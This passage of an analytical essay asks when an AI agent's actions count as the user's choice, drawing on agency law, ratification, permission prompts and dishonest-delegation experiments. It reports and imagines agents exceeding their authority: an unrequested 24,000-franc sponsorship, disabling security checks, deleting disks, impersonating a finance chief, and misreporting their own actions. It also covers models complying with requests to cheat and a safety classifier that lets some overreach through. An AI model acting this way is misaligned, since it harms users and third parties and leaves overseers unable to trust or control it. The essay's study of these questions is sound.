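Courts can apply agency law in the usual way when the agent is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, could be liable as an agent of the employers who used them. Workday, unlike its screening software, can hold authority from an employer and pay damages.

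### Rules for automated contracts

Legislators addressed automated contracts well before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of the agents' actions or saw the terms. According to the drafters' comments, the intention a contract normally requires comes from programming and using the machine.

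Section 10 of the Act offers some relief for mistakes, mainly to people dealing with someone else's program. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website may be able to cancel the order if the site gave no chance to correct the mistake and the customer acts promptly. The rule does not help a user whose own AI agent orders 100 instead of 10.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on a different procedure. Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

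Both conditions must hold. Suppose an AI agent is buying printer paper and offers a hundred times the normal price. The seller should realise there has been a mistake, so the buyer would have a good defence. But if the agent orders ten boxes at the normal price when the user wanted one, the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake and can rely on the order. Article 8 would apply only where a legislature had enacted it, since a model law is a template for national legislation.

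In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract with each other. B2C2 used its own software to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's system then automatically closed out some customers' positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at the only price available, which was about 10 bitcoins per ether, or roughly 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had written that price into the company's software as a fallback for times when it lacked market data.

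Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known the customers were making a mistake. Since a program has no knowledge, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. He hadn't known that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, so the contracts were valid and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

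The majority's approach depends on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A programmer who sets a fallback price knows what the program will offer when it lacks market data. It is much less clear whose knowledge counts when a language model settles on a price during a negotiation. The developer's engineers have never heard of the deal, and the user may have typed only one sentence. Mance's question is easier to apply to an AI agent because it doesn't require finding a person who knew the price beforehand.

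The contracts in *Quoine* bound the customers even though they hadn't chosen to pay 10 bitcoins for an ether. We already accept that people can be bound by a contract they signed without reading. But they at least know that the contract exists, while a user may not know that an AI agent made a deal overnight.

### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent, a product called Tasklet, agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at the World Economic Forum in Davos after a long conversation with a Swiss businessman. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* report, describes how the agent had searched the internet for people connected with the event and texted them.

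The reports differ on whether Heyneman had ruled out the sponsorship. The Star reports that the AI agent went "against his original instructions", while Yao writes that it went "beyond" them. If he had told it not to spend money, the sponsorship was forbidden and nobody could reasonably have thought he wanted it. If he hadn't mentioned money, his instructions left the choice open, and whether he authorised it depends on implied authority. The reprint is closer to the original reporting, but neither account quotes the instruction, and a journalist might use "against" loosely.

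Even if he never mentioned money, the case that he authorised the choice is weak. Customs at Davos give it some support. According to Swissinfo's *The price of having a say on AI in Davos*, companies and countries pay sums that can exceed $1 million to turn a shop or office there into a showcase for the week. A human assistant who knew Davos would expect some kinds of access to require payment. But the same article describes a small think tank that needed donations to cover C$9,000 for flights and modest lodgings for two people. An assistant to the founder of a tiny startup should have realised that 24,000 francs might be far too much and waited until he woke up.

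The payment was also unnecessary. Heyneman had asked for a speaking slot or, failing that, coffee with people he wanted to meet, so anyone who read the whole request would have known he would accept much less than a speech.

Yao agrees, arguing that a general request for speaking access or meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. Yao concedes that "authorisation" can be read either way, since Heyneman may have authorised broad outreach while intending only a speaking slot or some meetings. Heyneman would also bear some of the fault if he had knowingly given the AI agent blanket authority to sign contracts or make payments.

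Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that problems with AI agents can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Neither account of the Davos case describes conflicting instructions in Heyneman's prompt. Lee also told the *New York Times* that a user might let an AI agent draft any number of emails but require it to check before sending any. A similar rule for text messages would have required the AI agent to check with Heyneman before agreeing to the sponsorship.

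It is harder to say whether the deal bound him. If an American court applied section 14, the contract could be valid even though he was asleep when the AI agent made it. Under UNCITRAL's Article 8, he could plausibly argue that he had no reason to expect a request for a speaking slot to end in a sponsorship. He would also have to show that the businessman knew or should have known this, which would be difficult if everything in the messages suggested that Heyneman was willing to pay. The businessman might also argue that the agent had apparent authority because Heyneman had set it up to negotiate for him. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz considers it unsettled when a consumer's AI agent can bind the consumer.

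Heyneman eventually paid a much smaller sum, but that doesn't settle the question, and neither account mentions a court ruling. Even if a court had accepted that he never authorised the sponsorship, it could have held him to all 24,000 francs because the businessman had reasonably relied on the messages.

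## Whether approving a step or keeping the result makes it the user's

Even if an instruction didn't authorise a choice, the user can make it their own by agreeing to it. They might approve the AI agent's plan, approve a single step, switch off the approval prompts, or keep the result. Each of these can look like consent in a run log, but people can only agree to what they know about. The law of agency has long dealt with how much they need to know, mostly in cases where someone agreed after the act was done.

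### Ratification

A principal *ratifies* an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. Suppose a clerk orders $600 of paper against instructions, and the shop owner finds out but keeps the order. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, the order then has the same legal effect as if the clerk had had actual authority.

*Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a Ninth Circuit decision, quotes the Restatement's commentary on what a principal has to know for a ratification to be binding. A ratification doesn't bind a principal who didn't know the material facts, unless the principal knew that some were missing and ratified anyway. Under the commentary on section 4.06, principals also take the risk of missing facts if they know enough that a reasonable person would investigate, but ratify without investigating. In one example, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old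 building and accepts the agent's purchase of it without an inspection. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal has to pay for it.

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, adds in *Ratification* that the consent must be specific. Telling an agent "whatever you did is fine" is too open-ended to ratify anything. DeMott also describes a lawyer who settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by doing so. The court held that taking the money didn't clearly show ratification.

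Like the rest of agency law, these rules apply to an AI agent only by analogy. They are useful for judging authorship because they depend on what the person knew, though treating later approval as if it had been given before the act is a legal fiction.

### Keeping working software

Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a booking page. To get it working, the agent switches off a security check and copies code from a project whose licence forbids commercial use. The user finds that the page works and puts it online. Has the user ratified both methods by keeping the page?

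Approving a step or keeping its result arguably makes it the user's. DeMott accepts that a court may infer consent when a principal keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act. Most legal systems also stop a principal from enforcing a deal against a third party while rejecting the parts they dislike. Someone who ratifies a contract is responsible for the false statements that secured it. If the cloud supplier waived the $900 fee because of the email in choice 6, a user who read the email and kept the waiver could be liable for the lie.

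*Kristensen* is a closer comparison for the security check and the copied code, which weren't terms of a deal with anyone. A marketing company called Click Media paid other firms to find customers for lenders. One of them, AC Referral, sent text messages that broke a federal law on telephone marketing. Click Media's contract allowed text messages and required AC Referral to obey that law. The plaintiff argued that Click Media had ratified the unlawful texts by taking the benefits without looking into how AC Referral got them. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because Click Media didn't know the texts were unlawful and text marketing was too common to count as a warning sign.

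The same court, the Ninth Circuit, was less forgiving in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), a case about student loans. It held that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified debt collectors' unlawful calls. According to *A Radical Change to Ratification*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, audits had suggested that the collectors might be breaking the law, and USA Funds had failed to correct the problem. The court also thought that a jury could find ratification through wilful ignorance.

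So a user who keeps working software ratifies only the methods they knew about, and perhaps those they had a clear reason to look into. If the AI agent's final message said it had "temporarily disabled login checks", a user who read that and published the page anyway would have a hard time disowning the decision. They could more easily disown the copied code if nothing had pointed to it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, is stricter because it requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge.

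Users may be least likely to know about the problems that matter most. In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure in the researchers' taxonomy, then rated how serious each kind was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). For example, they rated bypassing a security control as both serious and hard to notice.

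The researchers asked for opinions about how easy failures are to notice, but didn't test whether anyone caught one. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, so some of the correlation may come from unfamiliarity. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that a satisfied user knew how the AI agent did the work.

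Reading the AI agent's summary may not help. Mittal and colleagues found 679 complaints on Reddit about AI agents that misreported their actions, such as one that claimed to have updated a file it hadn't touched. One survey participant now checks the code changes instead of trusting the summary. A user who does that knows much more about what they are accepting.

### Approving a plan

Some AI agents can show the user a plan before they start. Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) gives a useful test for consent to such a plan. It concerns acts that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, such as competing with the principal. The principal must consent to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. The agent must also disclose the material facts, including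 those it should know, unless the principal already knows them or has indicated a wish not to.

By this standard, a user who approves a plan to "delete the temporary files in the build folder" has chosen those deletions, even without seeing a list of the files. A plan to "tidy up the project" doesn't specify a type of act, so approving it adds little to the original instruction. If the agent had found that one of the temporary files was somebody's only draft, it should have mentioned this in the plan.

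Users seem to consider plans before approving them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Users may have rejected some of the plans because they wanted a different design, but they would still have had to read the plan to know that. Approval of a plan is therefore fairly good evidence that the user chose what was in it.

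A user's approval of a plan is not evidence that they chose anything outside it. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user as complaining, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." If a user approved a plan to repair a database and the AI agent replaced the database instead, the approval is a reason to think that the user did not choose the replacement.

### Approving a single step

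Approving a command makes it the user's own choice only if they know roughly what the command does, what it acts on and whether they can undo it. A permission prompt should be the clearest way to make a choice this way, because it is usually for one command. A user who clicks yes to "delete disk 4" has chosen to delete the disk if they read the prompt, but has chosen only to let the AI agent continue if they didn't.

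Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which discusses "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic didn't break the figure down by how risky the prompts were. Its more recent figure, from August 2026, is 97%.

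Neither rate shows by itself that users are inattentive. Suppose 93 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, such as running a test, and the other seven are for commands that would do damage. A user who reads every prompt and judges perfectly will approve 93%, but so will a user who ignores the text and refuses seven at random. To tell these users apart, we need to know which prompts they refused.

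A perfectly careful user would reject two harmful prompts. If users instead approved 93% of prompts indiscriminately, the chance that they would approve both harmful ones is 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86%. At a 97% approval rate, it would be about 94%.

Anthropic has since run an experiment that comes closer to measuring attention. It hired 1,053 professional testers, told them they were in a coding study, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

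This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. They may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Even so, a judge shouldn't give much weight to a click on "approve" late in a long session if the log shows nothing else.

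Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that people sometimes approve harmful actions they didn't explicitly request. The comparison doesn't prove that manual approval caused more harm, because a model graded the sessions and people may use the two modes for different work.

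### Regretting an email that went well

A user can also ask for an action and still feel that the AI agent went too far. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one task, OpenClaw drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. On five-point scales, the students rated the email task's success at 3.70 on average, and their desire for the AI agent to ask before acting at 4.65. All 20 commented on the lack of confirmation.

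Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, a user's regret that an AI agent did a task competently but went beyond what the user would have authorised. The students' average wish for approval was only 2.40 when OpenClaw checked which version of an assignment to submit, even though the stakes were higher. The student could still check that answer before handing anything in.

Sending the email was probably authorised, because the task was to draft *and send* it. One student conceded having told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it, in case they wanted to add or leave out some context. In the terms used for the cloud bill, the student specified the sending and left the wording open. The students seem to regret mostly the wording, which they had no chance to approve.

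The email also got the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some students may simply have disliked it. The researchers inferred regret from written comments and ratings, without asking about it directly. Their study is good evidence that people want to see an irreversible message before it goes out, but wanting to check the message doesn't cancel the instruction they already gave.

### Switching approvals off

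Many users choose not to see the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Others write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. A rule that allows any Python program permits almost anything, even though it looks narrow, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

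Section 8.06 allows a principal to consent without knowing the facts if they have indicated that they don't want to know them. Switching off approvals might count as indicating this. But the consent still has to concern a specific act or a specified type of act. "Don't ask me before deleting files in this folder" meets that condition, but "Don't ask me about anything" is too broad, so the judge would have to work out from the original instruction what the user authorised.

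Turning off an approval prompt can make a type of action the user's choice only if the user knows what type of action the AI agent will now take without asking. A user who clicks "don't ask again" when the agent asks to run some tests may believe they have agreed only to more tests.

In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in the user's place. Anthropic's rules require it to treat whatever the AI agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk. In a test on 52 real cases where an AI agent had gone too far, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as approval for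 a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence". A human judge could easily make the same mistake by treating a setting, or an earlier click on a similar prompt, as consent to everything that followed.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person is harmed to protect the system's reputation.

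One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took much of the blame for decisions they made based on that display. A permission prompt can mislead in a similar way, because it shows the command the AI agent will run if approved but may not show what the command will destroy.

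The idea fits approval prompts in other ways too. The deployer decides how often they appear and what they contain, and Anthropic itself writes that the prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. If something goes wrong, the user's approval is in the log, so it is easy to blame them.

Unlike a plant operator during an emergency, a user of Claude Code can stop the AI agent, ask what a command does, or do the job themselves. If they click through the prompts or turn them off because reading them is tedious, they have freely chosen convenience over review. They authored that choice, but it was a choice to accept a risk, which is different from choosing each thing the agent then does. Whether accepting that risk was careless is a question about the duty to supervise.

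The reply is also much weaker when the user never changed the settings. Someone who just opened Claude Code after auto mode became the default in August 2026 had not chosen convenience.

### The six deleted disks

In choice 3 of the cloud-bill example, one of the six deleted disks held the only copy of some old accounts, and it was unclear whether the original instruction authorised the deletion. The user's approval can settle that question, but only as far as the user knew what they were approving.

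| What the user did | What the user knew | Whether approval makes the deletion theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a plan to "reduce storage costs" | Storage would change somehow | No |
| Approved a plan to delete the six disks, marked "contents not checked" | Which disks would go, and that nobody had looked inside | Yes, along with the risk |
| Read and approved each deletion in manual mode | Which disks would go | Yes |
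| Clicked through the same prompts unread | That the AI agent was asking for something | Doubtful |
| Left auto mode on by default | Nothing about the disks | No |
| Deliberately turned off all prompts | That the AI agent could act without asking | No, though they accepted a risk |

The user who reads the prompts in manual mode chooses to delete the disks but not to lose the accounts, because they don't know the accounts are there. If each prompt showed only a command and a long identification number, and the six appeared among eighty others, then blaming the user for the lost accounts would be close to what Elish describes. The resemblance would be much weaker if the prompts had warned that the deletion was permanent and that nobody had checked the contents. Like the old building in the chandelier example, that warning would give the user a reason to look before agreeing.

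Elish's objection is strongest for the user in default auto mode, who neither saw the deletion nor chose to avoid seeing it. The reply about convenience is strongest for the user who deliberately turned the prompts off, but even that user didn't choose these six disks for deletion and might have refused if asked.

Keeping the result does less to make a choice the user's than it might seem. By the next morning the disks are gone, and refusing the $350 monthly saving wouldn't bring them back, so accepting the lower bill is weak evidence that the user agrees with the deletion. But suppose the cloud provider keeps deleted disks for a week. If the user reads in the log that one of them contained the accounts, and lets the week run out to save the money, the permanent loss of the accounts is the user's own choice.

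## Users who leave the method open on purpose

In 1170 Henry II of England lost his temper in front of his household over Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. He is traditionally quoted as saying "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?", but Edward Grim, a clerk who was with Becket when he was killed, recorded a complaint that the king's men were letting a low-born cleric treat him with contempt. Henry gives no order in either version. Four knights crossed the Channel and killed Becket in his cathedral. Henry later swore that he had neither ordered nor wanted the killing, though he accepted that his anger had prompted it.

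If that was true, the knights made the choice and Henry spoke recklessly. But if he spoke as he did because he expected one of them to act and preferred not to give the order, the killing was his choice as well as theirs, and leaving the order unspoken was part of his method.

A user can treat an AI agent the same way, by setting a goal and leaving the method vague in the hope that the agent will use one the user would rather not name. This is the best case for saying that a user authored a choice they never specified, because they intended it. But that intention is hard to prove. Two users could type the same sentence about a cloud bill, and the agent could respond to both with the same fake email, though only one of them was hoping for it.

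### Delegation between people

Economists have found that people sometimes delegate to distance themselves from a selfish decision. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when a hired agent decided, and often close to nothing.

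Delegating can also protect people from punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in groups of four to divide 20 points, either fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the other two. The first player could choose the split or hand the decision to the second player. One of the last two players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. In another version, the first player could hand the decision to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

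| How the group got the unfair split | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated and second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player chose it (version with the die) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| First player delegated to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

People seemed to delegate partly to protect themselves from punishment. Only 17% of first players handed over the decision when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could.

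An AI agent picks between options in response to a situation, as the second player does, but like the die, it is not very satisfying to punish. First players who delegated to a person received about a third of the punishment they would have received for choosing the unfair split themselves, while those who delegated to the die received nearly two thirds. If people see an AI agent as more like a die, a user who delegates to one to avoid blame will escape only part of it.

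More recent evidence supports this. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The result is a reason to doubt that users can easily shift blame onto AI agents, although working alongside an AI isn't the same as giving it orders.

These experiments measure blame, which is a poor guide to authorship. The second player was free to choose the fair split, and 60% of those given the decision did. When one chose the unfair split, the players who punished mainly that person were arguably right about whose choice it was. But punishment also depended on luck: first players who delegated to the die lost an average of 2.98 points when it produced the unfair split and only 0.56 when it produced the fair one, although they had made the same decision.

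### Rules, examples and goals

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues reported the main experiments on dishonest delegation to machines in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They paid people to report ten die rolls, from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting.

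| Way of reporting | What the person did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules for a machine | Set the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data for a machine | Picked a set of example reports that was honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A goal for a machine | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

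A second study with 801 people made delegation optional and found almost the same rates among those who delegated.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of spelling out a lie. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to think about the lie while writing it, but someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't, and can tell themselves that the machine worked out the rest.

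People probably weren't turning the dial at random, although the 15% honesty figure is close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest, so random choice would have made about 14% of people "honest". The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest group cheated as much as they could, whereas random choice would have put only one in six of them at that setting.

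In this task, the only way to earn more was to misreport a roll. A person who set the dial to "maximize profit" had therefore chosen that method without naming it, and a claim that they had left the method to the machine would be hard to take seriously. The cloud bill is different because most ways to cut server costs are honest. A user's goal is good evidence that they wanted a bad method only if they knew there was no good one.

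People also did not seem to look for deniability. About half delegated whichever kind of instruction the machine took, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when it took vague ones.

### Dishonest requests in plain words

A third study is more relevant because users of AI agents type sentences instead of turning dials. In this study, 390 people wrote instructions for a chatbot and for a human who would report rolls on their behalf. Going by what participants said they wanted, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is about the same as with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial, even though people can easily hint in plain language. Participants didn't ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

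Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then hinted at cheating by adding, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

Independent raters classed 25% of the instructions as requests for partial cheating, but by the writers' own account only 10% were. Either the writers played down what they wanted or the raters saw hints that weren't there. A judge reading a user's prompt is in the same position as the raters and could see hints that aren't there.

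The human and AI delegates differed most when the instruction called for cheating as much as possible. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for matching what the writer wanted. These people still complied with only 25–40% of requests for maximum cheating across the die-roll task and a similar one about reporting income for tax. The AI models complied with about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding a sentence forbidding misreporting to the end of the user's message did the most to stop the models, and worked better than putting it in the system prompt.

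All of those models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current ones. Current models differ widely in how readily they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether AI agents pick up cheating from a teammate. When the teammate stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did, and three other models cheated in 78–83% of cases. The experiment didn't test how the models would respond to a user's hint, but it does show that two users with the same hope could have very different grounds for expecting it to come true, depending on the model.

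Expectation matters here because a user doesn't author a choice just by hoping for it. If a user privately wishes that an AI agent would lie to a supplier but has no reason to think it will, any lie it tells is a lucky accident. The choice becomes the user's when they give the instruction in order to get the lie.

### Wilful blindness

A user who leaves the method open on purpose may also deliberately avoid finding out which method the agent used. The legal doctrine of *wilful blindness* addresses this by treating people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it.

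The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer. A subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied it. The subsidiary then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. SEB sued the subsidiary for inducing others to infringe the patent, which required proof that the subsidiary knew about the infringement.

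The Court held that wilful blindness was enough. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Someone who merely should have known is only negligent, and someone who knew of a substantial risk and ignored it is only reckless.

Users who leave Claude Code in its default auto mode and never open the log don't meet this test, because they have taken no deliberate step. A user might meet it by typing "don't tell me how you got the fee waived" after the AI agent lied to a supplier the week before.

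Wilful blindness counts only as knowledge, not as intent. The man in Anscombe's example knew that the water he was pumping was poisoned, but he didn't intend to poison anyone. So a court might treat a user as knowing that an AI agent would lie, and hold them liable for the lie, without finding that they wanted it. To find that the lie was the user's own choice, a judge also needs evidence that the user gave the instruction in order to make the agent lie.

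### Acting through someone who doesn't know

In criminal law, an *innocent agent* is someone who carries out a criminal act for another person without the guilty knowledge or intention that the crime requires. The law treats the person who arranged the act as having committed the crime.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the example of *Saunders and Archer*, an English case from the 1570s. Saunders wanted to kill his wife and gave her a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their daughter, who died. Saunders was convicted of the daughter's murder.

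Krook is concerned with AI agents that hire people. An agent with a user's payment details can pay a person to do a physical job through labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. A newer site, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose. One of its listings asked for someone to meet "my human David" with a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

An AI agent can also divide a crime into jobs that look just as harmless. In Krook's example, a user gets an AI agent to plan a terrorist attack, and it hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a sporting event is and buy tickets to it. Each job is legal, and nobody who does only one of them could guess the purpose, so the people hired are innocent agents. Someone who suspects something and decides not to ask questions may not count as an innocent agent, because a court could treat that as wilful ignorance.

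So the people hired are not responsible, and neither is the AI agent, which can't have a guilty mind in law. The user is responsible only if the user had a guilty mind. In another of Krook's examples, a user types "make me lots of money", and the AI agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people to run it. The user is shocked, and Krook concludes that the user would not be criminally liable and that perhaps nobody would be.

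That conclusion seems right about authorship, even though it leaves a gap. Under innocent agency, a court can treat the acts of the people at the bottom as the user's, but the user must still have had the intention. If the user had typed the same five words hoping for a fraud, the doctrine would help convict them, and the case for authorship would be stronger than the one against Henry. The knights knew what they were doing and could have refused, so the killing was their choice too. When an AI agent works through people who don't know about the fraud, the user may be the only person who chose it.

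### Telling deliberate vagueness from ordinary brevity

Most short instructions are short because the user is busy or trusts the AI agent to fill in the rest. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the die-roll experiments, illustrates a deniable request with someone who says "minimize my tax burden" and looks the other way. But honest people say much the same thing to their accountants. Only the looking away makes the request suspicious, and anyone judging the user has to find evidence of that outside the instruction.

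Several things in a run log or a user's messages could be evidence that the user left the method open on purpose, though each has an innocent explanation that the judge should rule out.

| What the user did | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Gave the same instruction again after learning that the AI agent had used a bad method | Thought someone had fixed the problem |
| Told the AI agent not to report details | Wanted a short summary |
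| Removed a rule that would have blocked the method | The rule kept interrupting ordinary work |
| Set a target they knew no honest method could reach | Was hoping for a pleasant surprise |
| Gave precise instructions about everything except the doubtful step | Didn't know the step would come up |
| Switched to a model known for cheating | The model was cheaper or better at the job |

The most telling sign is usually that a user read the log, saw what the AI agent did, and sent it off again with the same words. On the first run, a user can honestly say that the method never occurred to them. After reading the log, they know what those words are likely to produce. The time stamps show the order of events, so the judge doesn't have to guess what the user knew.

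The last sign has some experimental support. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick a delegate after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. People preferred dishonest delegates, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Choosing a delegate for its record lets a user choose the method without writing any instruction. The choice counts against a user only if they knew the record, and few would.

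A user's answer to an AI agent's question can also show whether they left the method open on purpose or were simply being brief. Suppose the agent asks, "The supplier will only waive this fee for the finance chief. What should I do?" A user who was just being brief can easily say "leave it" or "ask her". If the user instead replies "I don't need to know, just get it waived", they have knowingly left the method open. They might only be in a hurry, but that's harder to believe if they answered the agent's other questions in detail.

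The judge should look for signs from before the choice that the user meant to leave the method open. The user's satisfaction with the result is weak evidence of this, for the same reasons that keeping working software is weak evidence of consent to how the AI agent made it.

### The email from the finance chief

In choice 6 of the cloud-bill example, the AI agent posed as the finance chief in an email to get a $900 fee waived. The case as first described contains none of these signs. The user typed one ordinary sentence and was appalled by the email. They had not mentioned the support contract, and the fee arose only because the agent cancelled that contract, so there is no reason to think they had a lie about the fee in mind.

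In a variant of this case, the AI agent sent a similar email to another supplier last month, and the user read it in the log. This month the user knows that leaving the support contract will trigger a fee. They give the same instruction and add, "No need to tell me how you deal with any fees." Unless there is a good innocent explanation, choice 6 is theirs even though the instruction never mentions impersonation, because they knew the method, had good reason to expect it again and arranged not to hear about it.

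In a third, harder version, the user has never seen the AI agent impersonate anyone. They think of it as pushy and hope it will bend the truth a little, perhaps by claiming that the company is about to move to a competitor. Instead, the agent poses as the finance chief. The user expected and wanted some dishonesty, but it is unclear whether they chose the impersonation.

The law on helping with crimes suggests a way to answer. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v. Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car to a country pub, knowing that the people in it were planning a terrorist attack but not what kind. The House of Lords upheld his conviction over the bomb the attackers planted, because a bombing was among the crimes he had in mind. Like the woman who tosses a coin between two restaurants, he didn't know which option it would be but had accepted each one.

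Beyond that range, a user can foresee a wrong without choosing it. Krook writes that a user who wants one crime can be liable for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible, relying on *Chan Wing-siu*. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v. Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the defendant intended to help with the crime. The judges in *Saunders and Archer* made a similar distinction more than four centuries ago. Archer had advised Saunders to poison his wife, but they didn't hold Archer guilty of the murder of Saunders's daughter, because he had never agreed to it.

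So if the third user wanted the agent to lie to the supplier, they authored a lie, but probably not the impersonation. They would have authored the impersonation too if they had been content with any lie that worked. A judge should be slow to assume that they were, because once a particular lie has come to light, it is easy to imagine that the user would have accepted any lie. The user may still have been careless to give the job to an AI agent they expected to be dishonest, and the supplier may have a claim against them either way.

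## Whether the AI agent is more like an employee or a contractor

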